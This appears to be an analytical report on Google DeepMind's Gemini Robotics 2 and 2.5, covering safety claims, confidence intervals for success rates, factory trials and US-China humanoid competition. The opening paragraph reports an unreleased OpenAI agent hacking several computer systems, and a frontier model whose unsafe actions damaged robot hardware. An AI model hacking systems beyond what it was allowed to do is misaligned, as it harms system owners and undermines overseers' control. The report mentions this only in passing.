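In his article on the July release, Will Knight of WIRED raised the concern that frontier models can behave unexpectedly, and sometimes dangerously, when they control robots. He cited a recent case in which an unreleased OpenAI agent hacked several computer systems. Parada agreed that safety is "even more pressing" for robots because they face so many different situations and a lot of uncertainty.

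Some evidence from real machines supports Knight's concern. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, mentions a team that let a frontier model steer a robot's hand directly and had to stop the tests after unsafe actions damaged the hardware. In DeepMind's design, ER 2 instead sends instructions to a VLA, which gives other software a chance to block a bad movement if that software is installed.

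### Is Gemini Robotics 2.5 safer?

In November, Parada said Gemini Robotics 2.5 was safer as well as more dexterous and reliable. The product page bases its safety claim on the model's active balancing. Better balance should mean fewer falls, and a robot that can step around a chair is less likely to lean over it.

That claim comes without a collision or fall rate. A useful test would put people and obstacles in the robot's path and measure how often the robot touched them, how hard, and how close it came when it didn't. The ER 2 scores can't replace such a test because they measure what the planner recognises, not where the VLA moves the robot's body.

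The new model's 20% to 30% gain in speed could make collisions more dangerous. If all of it came from faster movement, the robot's kinetic energy would rise by 44% to 69%, because energy grows with the square of speed. Part of the gain may instead come from shorter pauses, which add no energy to a collision.

### What Google DeepMind forbids

In the model card for ER 2, Google DeepMind bans use in healthcare, transportation and any other area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. It also requires users to exercise discretion before using the models in production, commercial or public settings.

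Read strictly, the ban could exclude much of what the July post advertises, because a humanoid that falls over in a living room can foreseeably injure someone. The ban probably doesn't cover every such robot, since it applies only in areas where safety protocols are also vital, but the card doesn't specify which robots it covers. A factory may satisfy the terms by fencing the robot off, so that a malfunction damages only the robot and whatever it is holding, but a robot is hard to fence off in a home.

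Google DeepMind's terms leave most of the responsibility for safety with whoever runs the robot. The company warns people who join its waitlist that it hasn't tested the models on every make of robot, and that they are responsible for using the models and the equipment safely. A developer who connects ER 2 to a humanoid therefore has to choose the scanner, set the force limits and decide what the robot should do when it has to stop.

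## How reliable would the robots be in real work?

Apollo 2 would probably need regular human help in real work. With Gemini Robotics 2, it failed more often than it succeeded at picking things up from the floor. With Gemini Robotics 2.5, it sorted metal brackets correctly 96% of the time in a Mercedes-Benz trial, which still means 40 failures per thousand attempts. DeepMind doesn't appear to have published the number of attempts behind either success rate, so both are less precise than they look.

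### How many attempts are behind the scores?

The text of Parada's July post gives no attempt counts, but Apollo 2's five scores with SharpaWave hands are all multiples of 4%, which is consistent with 25 attempts per task. Fifty attempts could produce the same scores only if the number of successes were even on all five tasks, which has about a 1 in 32 chance. With 100 attempts, every number of successes would have to be a multiple of four, which has about a 1 in 1,000 chance.

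If 25 is right, luck had a large effect on each score. Statisticians express this with a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit the observed score. The Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96.

| Task with SharpaWave hands | Successes out of 25 | 95% interval |
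| --- | --- | --- |
| Unscrew a bulb | 23 | 75% to 98% |
| Tie a trash bag | 11 | 27% to 63% |
| Seal a ziplock bag | 10 | 23% to 59% |
| Screw in a bulb | 9 | 20% to 55% |
| Use a dustpan | 8 | 17% to 52% |

The robot is clearly better at unscrewing a bulb than at the other four tasks, because the bottom of the interval for that task is above the top of the others. If two of those four tasks were equally hard, their scores would still differ by three or more successes almost half the time by chance.

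The scores for picking things up at different heights are consistent with slightly larger samples. The shelf and table scores match 29 and 26 successes in 38 attempts, and the floor score matches 16 in 35. If those guesses are right, the intervals are 61% to 87% for the shelf, 53% to 81% for the table and 30% to 62% for the floor. Apollo 2 almost certainly does worse at the floor than at the shelf. The evidence for a difference between table and floor is borderline, since a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in 20 if the two heights were equally hard. The gap between shelf and table is very weak evidence that one is harder than the other.

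The Franka Duo succeeded at precise insertion in 89.6% of attempts. DeepMind must have run at least 48 attempts, because no smaller number gives that percentage. If the robot succeeded in 43 of 48, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 78% to 95%.

All these intervals assume that the attempts were independent, which probably makes them too narrow. If DeepMind's testers had the robot try five different lamps five times each, for example, one awkward lamp would cause several failures. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between attempts at the same lamp, the 25 attempts would carry about as much information as 11 independent ones, and the interval for screwing in a bulb would widen to between 15% and 64%.

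### What counted as a success?

More attempts would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show what DeepMind counted as success, which the text of the July post doesn't define for any of the tasks. A robot that drops a bulb, picks it up and then screws it in might pass under one rule and fail under another. A loose knot in a trash bag could pass if the tester only looks at it but fail if the tester lifts the bag. The dustpan result depends on how many crumbs the robot could leave behind and still pass.

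Time limits also affect scores. A robot given three minutes to seal a bag will score higher than one given 30 seconds, if it can recover from its first mistakes.

The post also does not describe how closely the test scenes resembled the training demonstrations. If the demonstrations used the same lamp on the same table, 92% measures how well the robot repeats a familiar job. The same score would be far more impressive with lamps that were not in the training data. A buyer would want scores for both cases, since the difference between them gives some idea of how well the robot will work in a new building.

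### Simulated benchmarks and shared robot tests

Simulation solves the problem of small samples, but a precise score can still be a poor predictor of performance in real work. One example is LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated table-top tasks from 2023. Researchers usually run a model 50 times on each of its 40 tasks, and those 2,000 runs give a margin of error of less than one percentage point for scores near 100%. By 2025, the best VLAs averaged about 97%.

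Such a benchmark is saturated, meaning the leading models score so high that it can no longer tell them apart. The high scores also depended heavily on the original scenes. When LIBERO-Plus, a modified version from 2025, changed details such as the camera's position and the robot's starting posture, success rates could fall from 95% to below 30%.

Shared tests on real robots avoid this by letting many people choose the scenes. In RoboArena, a 2025 project, researchers at seven universities and institutes compared seven models on the same type of robot arm. Each tester picked a task, ran two models on it without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better. The researchers combined more than 600 of these comparisons into an overall ranking.

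No single laboratory can tune its model to the test under this arrangement, and blind comparison stops testers from favouring their own work. But the result is mainly a ranking, and the top-ranked model may still fail half the time. Outside laboratories would also need DeepMind's agreement to test its main VLAs this way.

### Testing a robot in generated video

DeepMind has tried a cheaper substitute for real tests, in which a video generator predicts what the robot's cameras would show. In the Gemini Robotics Team's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Google's Veo 2 video model on robot recordings and connected it to a VLA that controls ALOHA 2 arms. The test runs as a loop:

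1. The VLA receives an instruction and starting images from four cameras, and outputs commands for the next second.
2. Veo generates the images that those movements would produce.
3. The VLA takes the generated images as its new camera input and outputs more commands.
4. After eight seconds of video, a person marks the attempt as a success or a failure.

The team tested eight checkpoints this way on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, then ran the same combinations on real robots. Including later experiments, the study covered more than 1,600 real attempts. The generated videos ranked the checkpoints accurately, and the predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were consistently too low. DeepMind can therefore use the method to help choose which checkpoint to put on a robot, but not to give customers an accurate failure rate.

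If each checkpoint made one attempt at each combination on a real robot, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so two checkpoints a few points apart would be hard to rank even from real tests.

The researchers then used an image editor to change one thing in a scene at a time, and rebuilt the edited scenes on real tables. The best checkpoint's performance fell least when they added a soft toy that the robot had to ignore, more when they put a coloured cloth in the background, and most when the robot had to handle an unfamiliar object. Across these changes, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

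All five checkpoints in this part of the study did badly with unfamiliar objects. The generated videos suggest that this was partly because the VLA often moved towards a familiar object instead. For example, when instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, it moved towards a banana.

These were On-Device checkpoints from 2025, so their scores don't apply to Gemini Robotics 2. The order of difficulty is still useful for judging the July results. Apollo 2 is probably more likely to fail when given an odd-shaped bulb than when the wallpaper is different.

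An eight-second task at a table is also very different from a humanoid walking about for several minutes. Small errors in generated video can build up because each prediction starts from the previous one, and whether a bulb catches in its thread depends on forces that are barely visible in an image. Jobs like these would still need final tests on a real robot.

### From one attempt to a whole job

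Most useful jobs need several successes in a row. If a robot has to complete n steps and gets each one right with probability p, its chance of finishing without a miss is pⁿ. At Apollo 2's 45.7% success rate from the floor, the chance of clearing five objects at the first try is

0.457⁵ ≈ 2%

If attempts are independent, one retry per object would raise the chance of success on each object to about 71%, and the chance of clearing all five to about 17%. The samples are small, but even at a 62% success rate, the top of the interval for the floor, the robot would clear five objects without a miss only 9% of the time.

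ER 2 would also have to detect each miss. If it caught 82.4% of them, the same as its accuracy on video in Hansen and Xu's charts, the chance of clearing all five objects with one retry each would be about 13%.

The 2% figure understates how useful the robot would be, because low reliability mostly makes it slow when the job is harmless and has no deadline. On average, it would clear two of the five objects in a single pass, and it could then go round again. If every attempt had the same chance of success, it would need about 11 attempts to clear the floor, which would take five and a half minutes at 30 seconds per attempt.

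Retries don't help when the same problem causes every miss. Suppose Apollo 2 can always pick up a soft toy but can never get its fingers under a sheet of paper. A mix of the two could produce a 45.7% success rate, but retrying would never get the paper off the floor. Other failures make things worse, such as breaking a glass or letting a ball roll under the sofa. The July scores don't separate these kinds of failure, though the difference would matter to an owner.

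Long jobs need much higher success rates than any in the July charts. To finish five steps without a failure 90% of the time, a robot has to get each step right 97.9% of the time. For 20 steps, it needs 99.5%.

### The Mercedes-Benz trial

The best evidence from outside a laboratory comes from tests of the November model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, at two car plants. DeepMind, Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz put Apollo 2 on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). 凤凰网 adds that the lines were in regular use, whereas the model's gains on more than 200 other tasks were laboratory results.

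Sorting the brackets was a form of kitting, which means gathering parts before assembly. An ER model tracked the workflow, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The accounts don't mention walking, so the trial probably tested upper-body work more than whole-body control.

Google has not disclosed how long the task took, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line was running. Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's co-founder and chief executive, said performance improved markedly after just a few weeks of post-training, meaning further training of an existing model for a particular purpose. He said performance dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real line.

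A small drop is encouraging, because new lighting and containers often confuse a VLA. But the model scored 96% after weeks of training for that specific job. A factory could accept that, since it may need the same brackets sorted for years, but a household robot can't spend a few weeks learning each new chore.

The accounts describe the work as autonomous, so nobody was steering the robot, but it is unclear how often a person had to step in. Someone may have picked up dropped brackets, untangled the container or restarted the software. If the testers counted attempts with such help as successes, the robot was less independent than the figure implies.

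The uncertainty in the score also depends heavily on the number of attempts, which is not given. If the score came from 24 successes in 25 attempts, the 95% interval would run from 80% to 99%. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, it would run from 95% to 97%.

It is also unclear whether one attempt meant one bracket or one full container. Take a container that holds ten brackets:

| What the 96% counts | Success per bracket | Containers filled without a mistake |
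| --- | --- | --- |
| Single brackets | 96% | 66% |
| Full containers | 99.6% | 96% |

The reported task success rate could count either single brackets or containers. If it counts brackets, a third of the containers would need correcting, but if it counts containers, the robot makes only about four mistakes per thousand brackets.

### What would a factory need to know?

Forty failures per thousand attempts could be a minor nuisance or a reason to cancel the project, depending mainly on how long each one stops the work. Suppose Apollo 2 handles one bracket every 30 seconds, and each failure costs two minutes while someone comes over to fix it. The average time per bracket is then

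30 + 0.04 × 120 = 34.8 seconds

Output falls from 120 brackets an hour to 103, and a worker has to come over about every 15 minutes, so they can hardly leave to do another job. If the robot detects each dropped bracket and picks it up again in 15 seconds, the average time per bracket is 30.6 seconds and nobody has to come over. If the testers score only first tries, the success rate is 96% in both cases.

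Failures that nobody notices are a separate problem. A dropped bracket is obvious, but a left-hand bracket in a right-hand slot may reach the assembly station. If one in ten failures went unnoticed, four wrong brackets in every thousand would reach the line. A camera or a scale at the container could catch many of them and would cost far less than a humanoid.

The robot also has to keep up with the assembly line or work ahead of it. Car plants often finish about one car a minute, so a robot that had to supply ten brackets per car would have six seconds for each. Without a time per bracket, Mercedes-Benz's competitors can't tell whether supplying a line would take one Apollo 2 or five.

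A factory would also have to count the robot's own breakdowns. Motors overheat, finger joints wear and batteries run down, but a success rate based only on the robot's attempts doesn't include these problems. A robot that sorts 99% of brackets correctly but spends two days a week in repair could be worth less than one that sorts 96% correctly and never stops.

Collecting better figures wouldn't take long. To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one in a thousand, a robot would need to make about 3,000 attempts without a failure, which would take 25 hours at 30 seconds each. DeepMind and its partners could have gathered enough data for a precise failure rate in a week or so on a working line, and they may well have done so without publishing it. In mid-November, the project was still a proof of concept, intended to test whether the idea works rather than to meet a production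 target.

### What do other developers disclose?

Figure has published more than DeepMind about how one of its humanoids performed in a factory, though not everything a buyer would want. Its Figure 02 robot spent 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where it loaded sheet-metal parts for welding. In November 2025, Figure reported that the robot had run for more than 1,250 hours, loaded over 90,000 parts, and contributed to more than 30,000 cars.

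Figure also named its targets, which were for the robot to complete each full cycle within 84 seconds, place more than 99% of parts correctly in a shift, and need no human intervention. The company didn't give a full record of how often the robot met these targets, but it did disclose that the forearm was one of the parts most likely to fail.

The numbers allow a rough check that nobody can make for Apollo 2. About three parts went into each car, so the robot completed about 30,000 cycles. At 84 seconds each, those cycles would take 700 hours, a little over half the reported running time. The robot may have spent the remaining hours waiting for the line, working more slowly than planned or recovering from mistakes.

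BMW evidently considered the results good enough to continue. The plant expanded its use of humanoids in July 2026, when the newer Figure 03 began sorting parts there (Christa, 2026, *Humanoider Roboter sortiert bei BMW künftig Bauteile*). Figure had extensively reworked the robot for this work. Apollo 2 did a similar job for Mercedes-Benz, so failure rates and cycle times from both plants would allow an unusually fair comparison of the two humanoids.

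Physical Intelligence, the company behind the π0 model, reported a more useful measure in November 2025. Alongside success rates for jobs such as folding laundry and assembling boxes, it gave throughput, the number of successful tasks per hour. Throughput falls when a robot fails or works slowly, so a developer can't improve it just by making the robot more cautious. Training that included the robot's own practice more than doubled throughput on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The company also had a robot make espresso drinks for 13 hours, which tests endurance better than a video of one successful drink does.

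Toyota Research Institute tested its models more rigorously in 2025. Its researchers typically ran each model 50 times on a real task, shuffled the order of the models, and hid from the person running the test which model was in control. They published the sample sizes and the uncertainty in the results.

DeepMind's researchers follow many of the same practices in their technical papers. They alternated models on the same robot when they tested Gemini Robotics 1.5, and their video study gives the number of real attempts and the scoring rule. The company's launch posts for Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5 include much less of this information, even though customers are more likely to read them than the papers. Two more columns in a chart would show the attempt count and average time next to each percentage.

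## How does the release bear on competition between the United States and China?

Gemini Robotics 2 strengthens American companies in robot software, where they were probably ahead already, but it does little to reduce China's lead in making robots. By most estimates, Chinese companies shipped at least 95% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026. The hands DeepMind used in its whole-body tests came from a company in Beijing.

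Many people think American firms make better AI models for robots and Chinese firms make the hardware. The claim about hardware is easy to support, but the claim about models is harder to check because no public test appears to have compared Gemini Robotics 2 with a Chinese model. DeepMind is also only partly American, since it has an American owner but is based in London.

### Who makes the humanoids?

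Estimates of humanoid robot shipments for January to June 2026 vary by a factor of two. Smart Analytics Global, a Californian research firm, counted about 19,100 worldwide (GDN Online, 2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, and IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Koetsier, 2026). The head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000 (廖, 2026).

Different definitions of a humanoid robot probably explain part of the gap. Counterpoint includes the Beijing company Galbot, for example, whose main robots have arms and a torso but roll on wheels. 杨's *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (2026) gives Counterpoint's figures for the largest makers.

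| Maker | Base | Shipped, January to June 2026 | World share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgiBot | Shanghai | About 9,700 | 43% |
| Unitree | Hangzhou | Over 7,000 | 31% |
| Galbot | Beijing | Over 1,100 | 5% |
| UBTech | Shenzhen | About 1,000 | 4.4% |
| Leju | Shenzhen | 650 | 2.9% |

American makers are far behind in shipments. Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* reports that Figure, Agility Robotics and Tesla each shipped between 150 and 500 humanoids that year. Counterpoint's estimate for Tesla was higher, at nearly 5% of 2025 installations, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). If Smart Analytics Global is right that China's share in early 2026 was above 97%, all makers outside China combined shipped fewer than 600 robots in six months.

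The humanoid robot market is still growing quickly. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipments from July to September, bringing the year's total past 38,000, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). In August, Counterpoint had forecast just over 50,000 for 2026. Shipments would now pass that forecast even if they were 25% lower in October to December than in July to September.

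Most of these robots don't do the kind of work DeepMind is aiming for. In the first half of the year, more than 60% of shipments went to entertainment, education, research and data collection, and about 19% went to guiding visitors or shoppers. Manufacturing received 13% and warehouses 5%. Together, those last two shares of the 22,000 robots still come to about 4,000, which is probably several times what all American makers shipped for any purpose.

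Price is one reason for the Chinese lead. Unitree launched its G1 humanoid at $16,000 in 2024 and the smaller R1 at $5,900 in 2025. The American-Norwegian company 1X priced its household humanoid, NEO, at $20,000. These prices aren't directly comparable, because the basic G1 comes without working fingers and a pair of dexterous hands can cost thousands of dollars more.

The supply of parts is another reason. Chinese humanoid makers now buy more than 90% of their key parts in China, according to China Money Network's *China’s Dominance in Humanoid Robot Shipments Propels Global Scale-Up* (2026), which summarises a state-media report. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. An American company that avoids Chinese parts would therefore have a large cost disadvantage.

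### Is American software ahead?

American companies have several of the best-known robot models, but the strongest Chinese models are publicly available and improving. The main competing models differ as much in who can use them as in what they do.

| Model | Developer | Access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Robotics VLAs | Google DeepMind | Selected partners |
| π0 and π0.5 | Physical Intelligence, San Francisco | Open weights |
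| GR00T | Nvidia, California | Open weights |
| Optimus software | Tesla, Texas | Tesla's own robots |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | Unitree, Hangzhou | Open weights |

Open weights let anyone download the trained model, adapt it and run it on their own computers. Tesla has shown videos of Optimus but has published little that would allow a comparison.

Unitree released UnifoLM-VLA-0 in early 2026. The company built it by training Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 340 hours of robot recordings. A single version handled 12 kinds of table-top task on the G1. Unitree also reported a nearly perfect score on LIBERO, but so many models score near the top of that benchmark that it no longer shows who is ahead. Controlling a humanoid's legs, torso and hands together, as DeepMind's model does, is harder than the table-top tasks Unitree tackled with this model.

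DeepMind's best direct evidence of a lead dates from March 2025, when its first VLA beat a version of π0 that DeepMind had retrained itself. Both models were Western, and both now have newer versions.

RoboChallenge, a shared test on real robots, gives some evidence against a large American lead. The Chinese company Dexmal and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face started it in 2025. Its first set has 30 table-top tasks, each attempted ten times. In January 2026, Spirit v1.5, from the Chinese start-up Spirit AI, overtook π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence. Spirit v1.5 succeeded in about 50% of attempts and π0.5 in about 43%. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 6% of the time. Spirit AI also had more reason than Physical Intelligence to tune its model for the test. The result is therefore weak evidence that Spirit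 v1.5 was better, but fairly good evidence that it wasn't far behind.

The table does not show that American and Chinese companies build on each other's technology. Nvidia bases recent versions of GR00T on its Cosmos Reason models, which it developed from Alibaba's Qwen. Unitree and other Chinese makers put Nvidia computers in many of their robots. The United States could therefore lead in robot models while China advances in the underlying models, and China could lead in robots while depending on American chips.

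American companies probably still have the most capable robot models. DeepMind has shown a single model performing a wider range of skills on a wider range of robots than Unitree has. But DeepMind chose the tasks, and the robots often failed at them, so the size of the lead is hard to judge.

### Where DeepMind's demonstration robots come from

The robots and hands in the July release came from companies based in five countries.

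| Equipment | Company | Base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo 2 humanoid | Apptronik | Austin, Texas |
| SharpaWave hands | Sharpa | Singapore, with operations in Shanghai |
| Inspire hands | Inspire Robots | Beijing |
| Franka Duo arms | Franka Robotics | Munich |
| Two-fingered gripper | Robotiq | Quebec |
| Two-armed wheeled robot | Dexmate | California |
| Trossen arms | Trossen Robotics | Illinois |
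| Spot | Boston Dynamics | Massachusetts |

A robotics company can have owners, operations or suppliers outside its home country. South Korea's Hyundai Motor Group owns most of Boston Dynamics. Agile Robots, the Munich company that DeepMind thanks as a partner, bought Franka in 2023 and operates in both Germany and China. The SO101 arm usually uses motors from Feetech, a company in Shenzhen.

Apptronik agreed in 2025 to have the American manufacturer Jabil build its Apollo robots, but it doesn't appear to publish a list of suppliers for Apollo 2's motors, gears and sensors. Dexmate and Sharpa don't seem to publish full lists either, so outsiders can't calculate what share of the equipment is Chinese.

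The hands matter most because every humanoid success rate DeepMind published in July came from an American robot with hands from an Asian company.

This dependence is not necessarily deep. Humanoid Guide noted that the same checkpoint ran both kinds of hand and a gripper, which suggests DeepMind could switch suppliers if it had to, though it would need new recordings and might lose some dexterity. Replacing small motors and gears throughout a robot would be harder, since there are dozens of them and changing one can alter the weight and strength of a whole limb.

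### An Android for robots

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, has compared its robotics strategy to Android, the operating system that Google supplies to many phone makers. DeepMind would supply one model, and other companies would make the robots. Robot makers would save the cost of developing their own AI, and Google could put its model in many kinds of robots without building factories.

The comparison with Android is imperfect. Android's core is open source, so a phone maker can use it without asking Google, whereas DeepMind chooses who gets its VLAs. Nvidia's GR00T is closer to Android in that respect. Robots also differ from one another much more than phones do. The same app runs on thousands of phone models, but a robot with a new body still needs its own demonstrations.

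Openness matters particularly in mainland China, where Google doesn't offer its Gemini API. Chinese phone makers built huge businesses on Android's open core, but Chinese robot makers can't do the same with a model that Google keeps on its own servers or licenses to selected partners. If DeepMind can't work with them, its remaining potential partners are companies that together currently ship about 5% of humanoids, or less.

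DeepMind's partnerships are its way of getting access to robots:

- Apptronik has worked with DeepMind on humanoids since late 2024, and Google is also an investor. Sacra's *Google Shadow Robotics Partnership* calls the arrangement a "shadow robotics division" for Google, in which Apptronik supplies the robot body, the manufacturing and the industrial trials.
- Boston Dynamics agreed in January 2026 to use Gemini Robotics models on Atlas, its humanoid. Hyundai has announced plans for an American factory that could make 30,000 robots a year by 2028.
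- Agile Robots agreed in March 2026 to put DeepMind's models in its industrial robots and to collect data for DeepMind.

The work with Apptronik looks more like the approach of a company that makes both the robot and its model than like Android. Tesla and Figure in the United States and AgiBot and Unitree in China make both. Their engineers can move a camera or add a sensor to suit the model without negotiating with another company. These companies also control the data from their own robots. But each has to succeed at both jobs, and a model trained mainly on one robot body may be hard to sell to other companies.

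Open-weight models compete with both approaches. A small robot maker can adapt π0.5 or UnifoLM-VLA-0 without a contract, and keep using it if the developer changes its terms. DeepMind's model has to be good enough to make up for the control its customers give up. A factory might well accept that loss if Gemini Robotics fails half as often as an open model, but if the difference is a few percentage points, it would probably prefer a free model that runs on its own computers.

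### American restrictions

On 28 July 2026, two days before DeepMind's release, the US government closed its market to most new foreign-made humanoids. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve nearly all electronic devices before companies can sell them in the United States. It added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that can't get approval. The FCC (2026) acted on a finding by a group of government agencies that such robots could collect data on Americans or be hijacked remotely.

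The rule applies to mobile, networked robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), whatever the maker's nationality. It exempts fixed industrial robots, so a new version of the Franka Duo on a fixed base should be unaffected. Models approved before 28 July can stay on sale, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, but even a minor change to one may need a new approval. A Chinese maker could therefore keep selling an approved robot but be unable to sell an improved version.

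Robots made by American companies can also fail to meet the rule. To count as domestic, a robot must be made in the United States, and domestic parts must make up more than 65% of the cost of its parts, rising to 75% in 2029. Suppose a humanoid's parts cost $60,000, including $18,000 for imported hands. If everything else is American, the domestic share is 70%, which passes now but would fail in 2029. If the maker also imports $6,000 worth of motors and gears, the share falls to 60%, and the robot fails now.

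The government waives the parts test for commercially available off-the-shelf products. A company that sells the same robot widely might therefore assemble it in America from mostly Chinese parts and still comply, so much of the dependence would remain. A start-up that builds a few dozen customised robots may find it harder to qualify for the waiver.

Makers that fail the test can ask the Department of War for an exemption. Morrison Foerster considers approval highly unlikely for a robot that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers, even if its maker promises to move production to the United States. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports that the government has granted at least one waiver, to Intel for foreign-made factory robots.

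Congress had been working on similar measures. In June, members of both parties proposed the GUARD Act, which would put certain humanoids and four-legged robots from adversary countries on the same FCC list. In July, the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop the US military from using Chinese robots, according to *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026).

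Trade policy has moved more slowly. In September 2025, the Commerce Department began investigating imports of robots, industrial machinery and parts under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. On 28 October 2026, President Trump accepted the department's finding that these imports threaten national security but ordered negotiations instead of tariffs. Officials must update him within 180 days, by late April 2027, and he could then impose tariffs or quotas (Stan, 2026, *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*).

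Tariffs on parts could hurt the American companies they are supposed to help, because a maker with no domestic supplier would pay more for the same parts. Robert Little, a former robotics strategist at the components maker Novanta, worries most about America's shortage of sensors, actuators and precision gears, according to Yam News' *美國評估進口機器人威脅國安* (2026). Brendan Schulman of Boston Dynamics was more optimistic and took the decision as a strong sign that the government will support a domestic supply chain.

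The FCC's ban gives DeepMind's partners Apptronik and Boston Dynamics some protection in the United States, but not in Europe or Asia, where they still have to compete with Chinese manufacturers on price.

### Chinese support and the risk of a glut

China's government has backed humanoids for several years. In 2023, its industry ministry set a goal of mass production by 2025, and the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 includes humanoids among the technologies it promotes, according to Fortune (2026). In June 2026, several ministries started a programme to train humanoids in real workplaces. A state insurer covered some of the risk of AgiBot's exports.

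American critics argue that this support makes competition unfair. John Moolenaar, the Republican congressman who sponsored the GUARD Act, accuses Unitree and others of using subsidies to flood the market with artificially cheap robots, as Ripon Advance reported in *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times reported in *US commerce secretary reportedly signals possible action on Chinese robots after review* (2026) that Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese industry alliance, answered similar criticism by saying that Chinese robots sell because they are competitive.

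Unitree's accounts partly support Xiang's view. In the first nine months of 2026, the company made a net profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.817 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That 21% margin makes it unlikely that Unitree sells every robot at a loss. But it also sells four-legged robots, and profits on those could offset losses on humanoids. State support for its suppliers or customers could also raise its profits without appearing as a subsidy in its accounts.

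In November 2025, China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned of a bubble in humanoid robots, with more than 150 companies making similar machines. The warning may reflect how few robots most of these companies sell. By Counterpoint's figures, makers outside the five largest shipped a total of about 2,500 to 3,000 robots over six months in early 2026. Even if Chinese companies made all of them, 145 makers would have averaged only about 20 each.

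Many of those makers will probably fail or merge. That would hurt investors but wouldn't necessarily weaken China's position, because the surviving companies could hire the engineers and keep the suppliers. A collapse in demand would be more serious. Demand for robots at shows and reception desks depends partly on novelty, and a shopping centre that rents a dancing humanoid this year may not want one next year.

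### Will software or production decide it?

The case for software is that customers can already buy a capable humanoid body for the price of a car, but few can get it to do an ordinary day's work. In DeepMind's July tests, Apollo 2 failed at more than half of its attempts to pick things up from the floor. If one company were first to make humanoids capable of ordinary work, its model could make existing robots far more valuable, and manufacturers would compete to get it. On this view, a lead in shipments is worth little when the robots are used mostly to entertain and greet people.

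A lead in software may not last long. Figure announced whole-body control about six months before DeepMind did, and Physical Intelligence, Nvidia and Unitree all give away the weights of capable models. A company can download one of these models much faster than it can build a gear factory.

Those who expect production to decide the contest also point to costs. In many industries, the cost of a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total output doubles. If that percentage were 15% for humanoids, a figure used here only for illustration, a maker's cost per robot would be about 58% lower after 20,000 robots than after 500. AgiBot had made 20,000 robots by September, while American makers' total output is still low. Prokerala's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026) reports that Michael Robbins, who heads an American trade association for uncrewed vehicles,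 told Congress that China is repeating the strategy it used to dominate drones.

Robots at work can also produce training data. DeepMind collected thousands of hours of demonstrations over 12 months for its first VLA. If the 9,700 robots that AgiBot shipped in early 2026 each recorded one useful hour a day, they would collect a comparable amount in about a day.

That comparison makes AgiBot look stronger than it is, because most humanoids aren't doing useful work with their hands. If 18% of its robots work in factories and warehouses, as in the wider market, the figure falls to about 1,700 hours a day. Much of that footage would show the same few movements thousands of times, and some customers won't allow recordings to leave the building. A robot's own attempts also include mistakes, so a model can learn less directly from them than from a skilled operator's demonstrations. Still, the factory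 fleet could produce thousands of hours a week, and failures are useful for training a model by trial and error.

DeepMind is betting that it needs less of this data, because its models learn from the web, video and several types of robot at once. Its 2025 results with Apollo partly support the bet, since recordings from other robots helped the humanoid a lot.

China's advantage in production seems safer for now than DeepMind's in software. Chinese makers can adopt better software as it appears, including open models from American companies, while DeepMind's partners need years to build up comparable output. Hyundai plans to make 30,000 robots a year by 2028. In the third quarter of 2026, the world's makers, nearly all of them Chinese, were already shipping humanoids at more than twice that rate. To outweigh China's lead in production, DeepMind's software would have to stay clearly ahead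 until its partners have enough robots to sell.

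## How did press and public receive it, amid videos of humanoids failing?

Most news stories presented Gemini Robotics 2 as a step forward, and several added that the robots were still slow or clumsy. Few reported the low success rates. Online, people objected to the short clips, the slow movement and the choice of such a complicated robot. By then, videos of other humanoids falling over or kicking bystanders had been circulating for months.

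### What the press stressed

Parada told WIRED that the release was a milestone on the way to "physical AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning a robot that can do anything a person can. The article also included a warning about letting such models control machines in homes and workplaces. It said humanoids could screw in light bulbs and tie trash bags but gave no success rates. In DeepMind's tests, Apollo 2 failed at both tasks more often than it succeeded.

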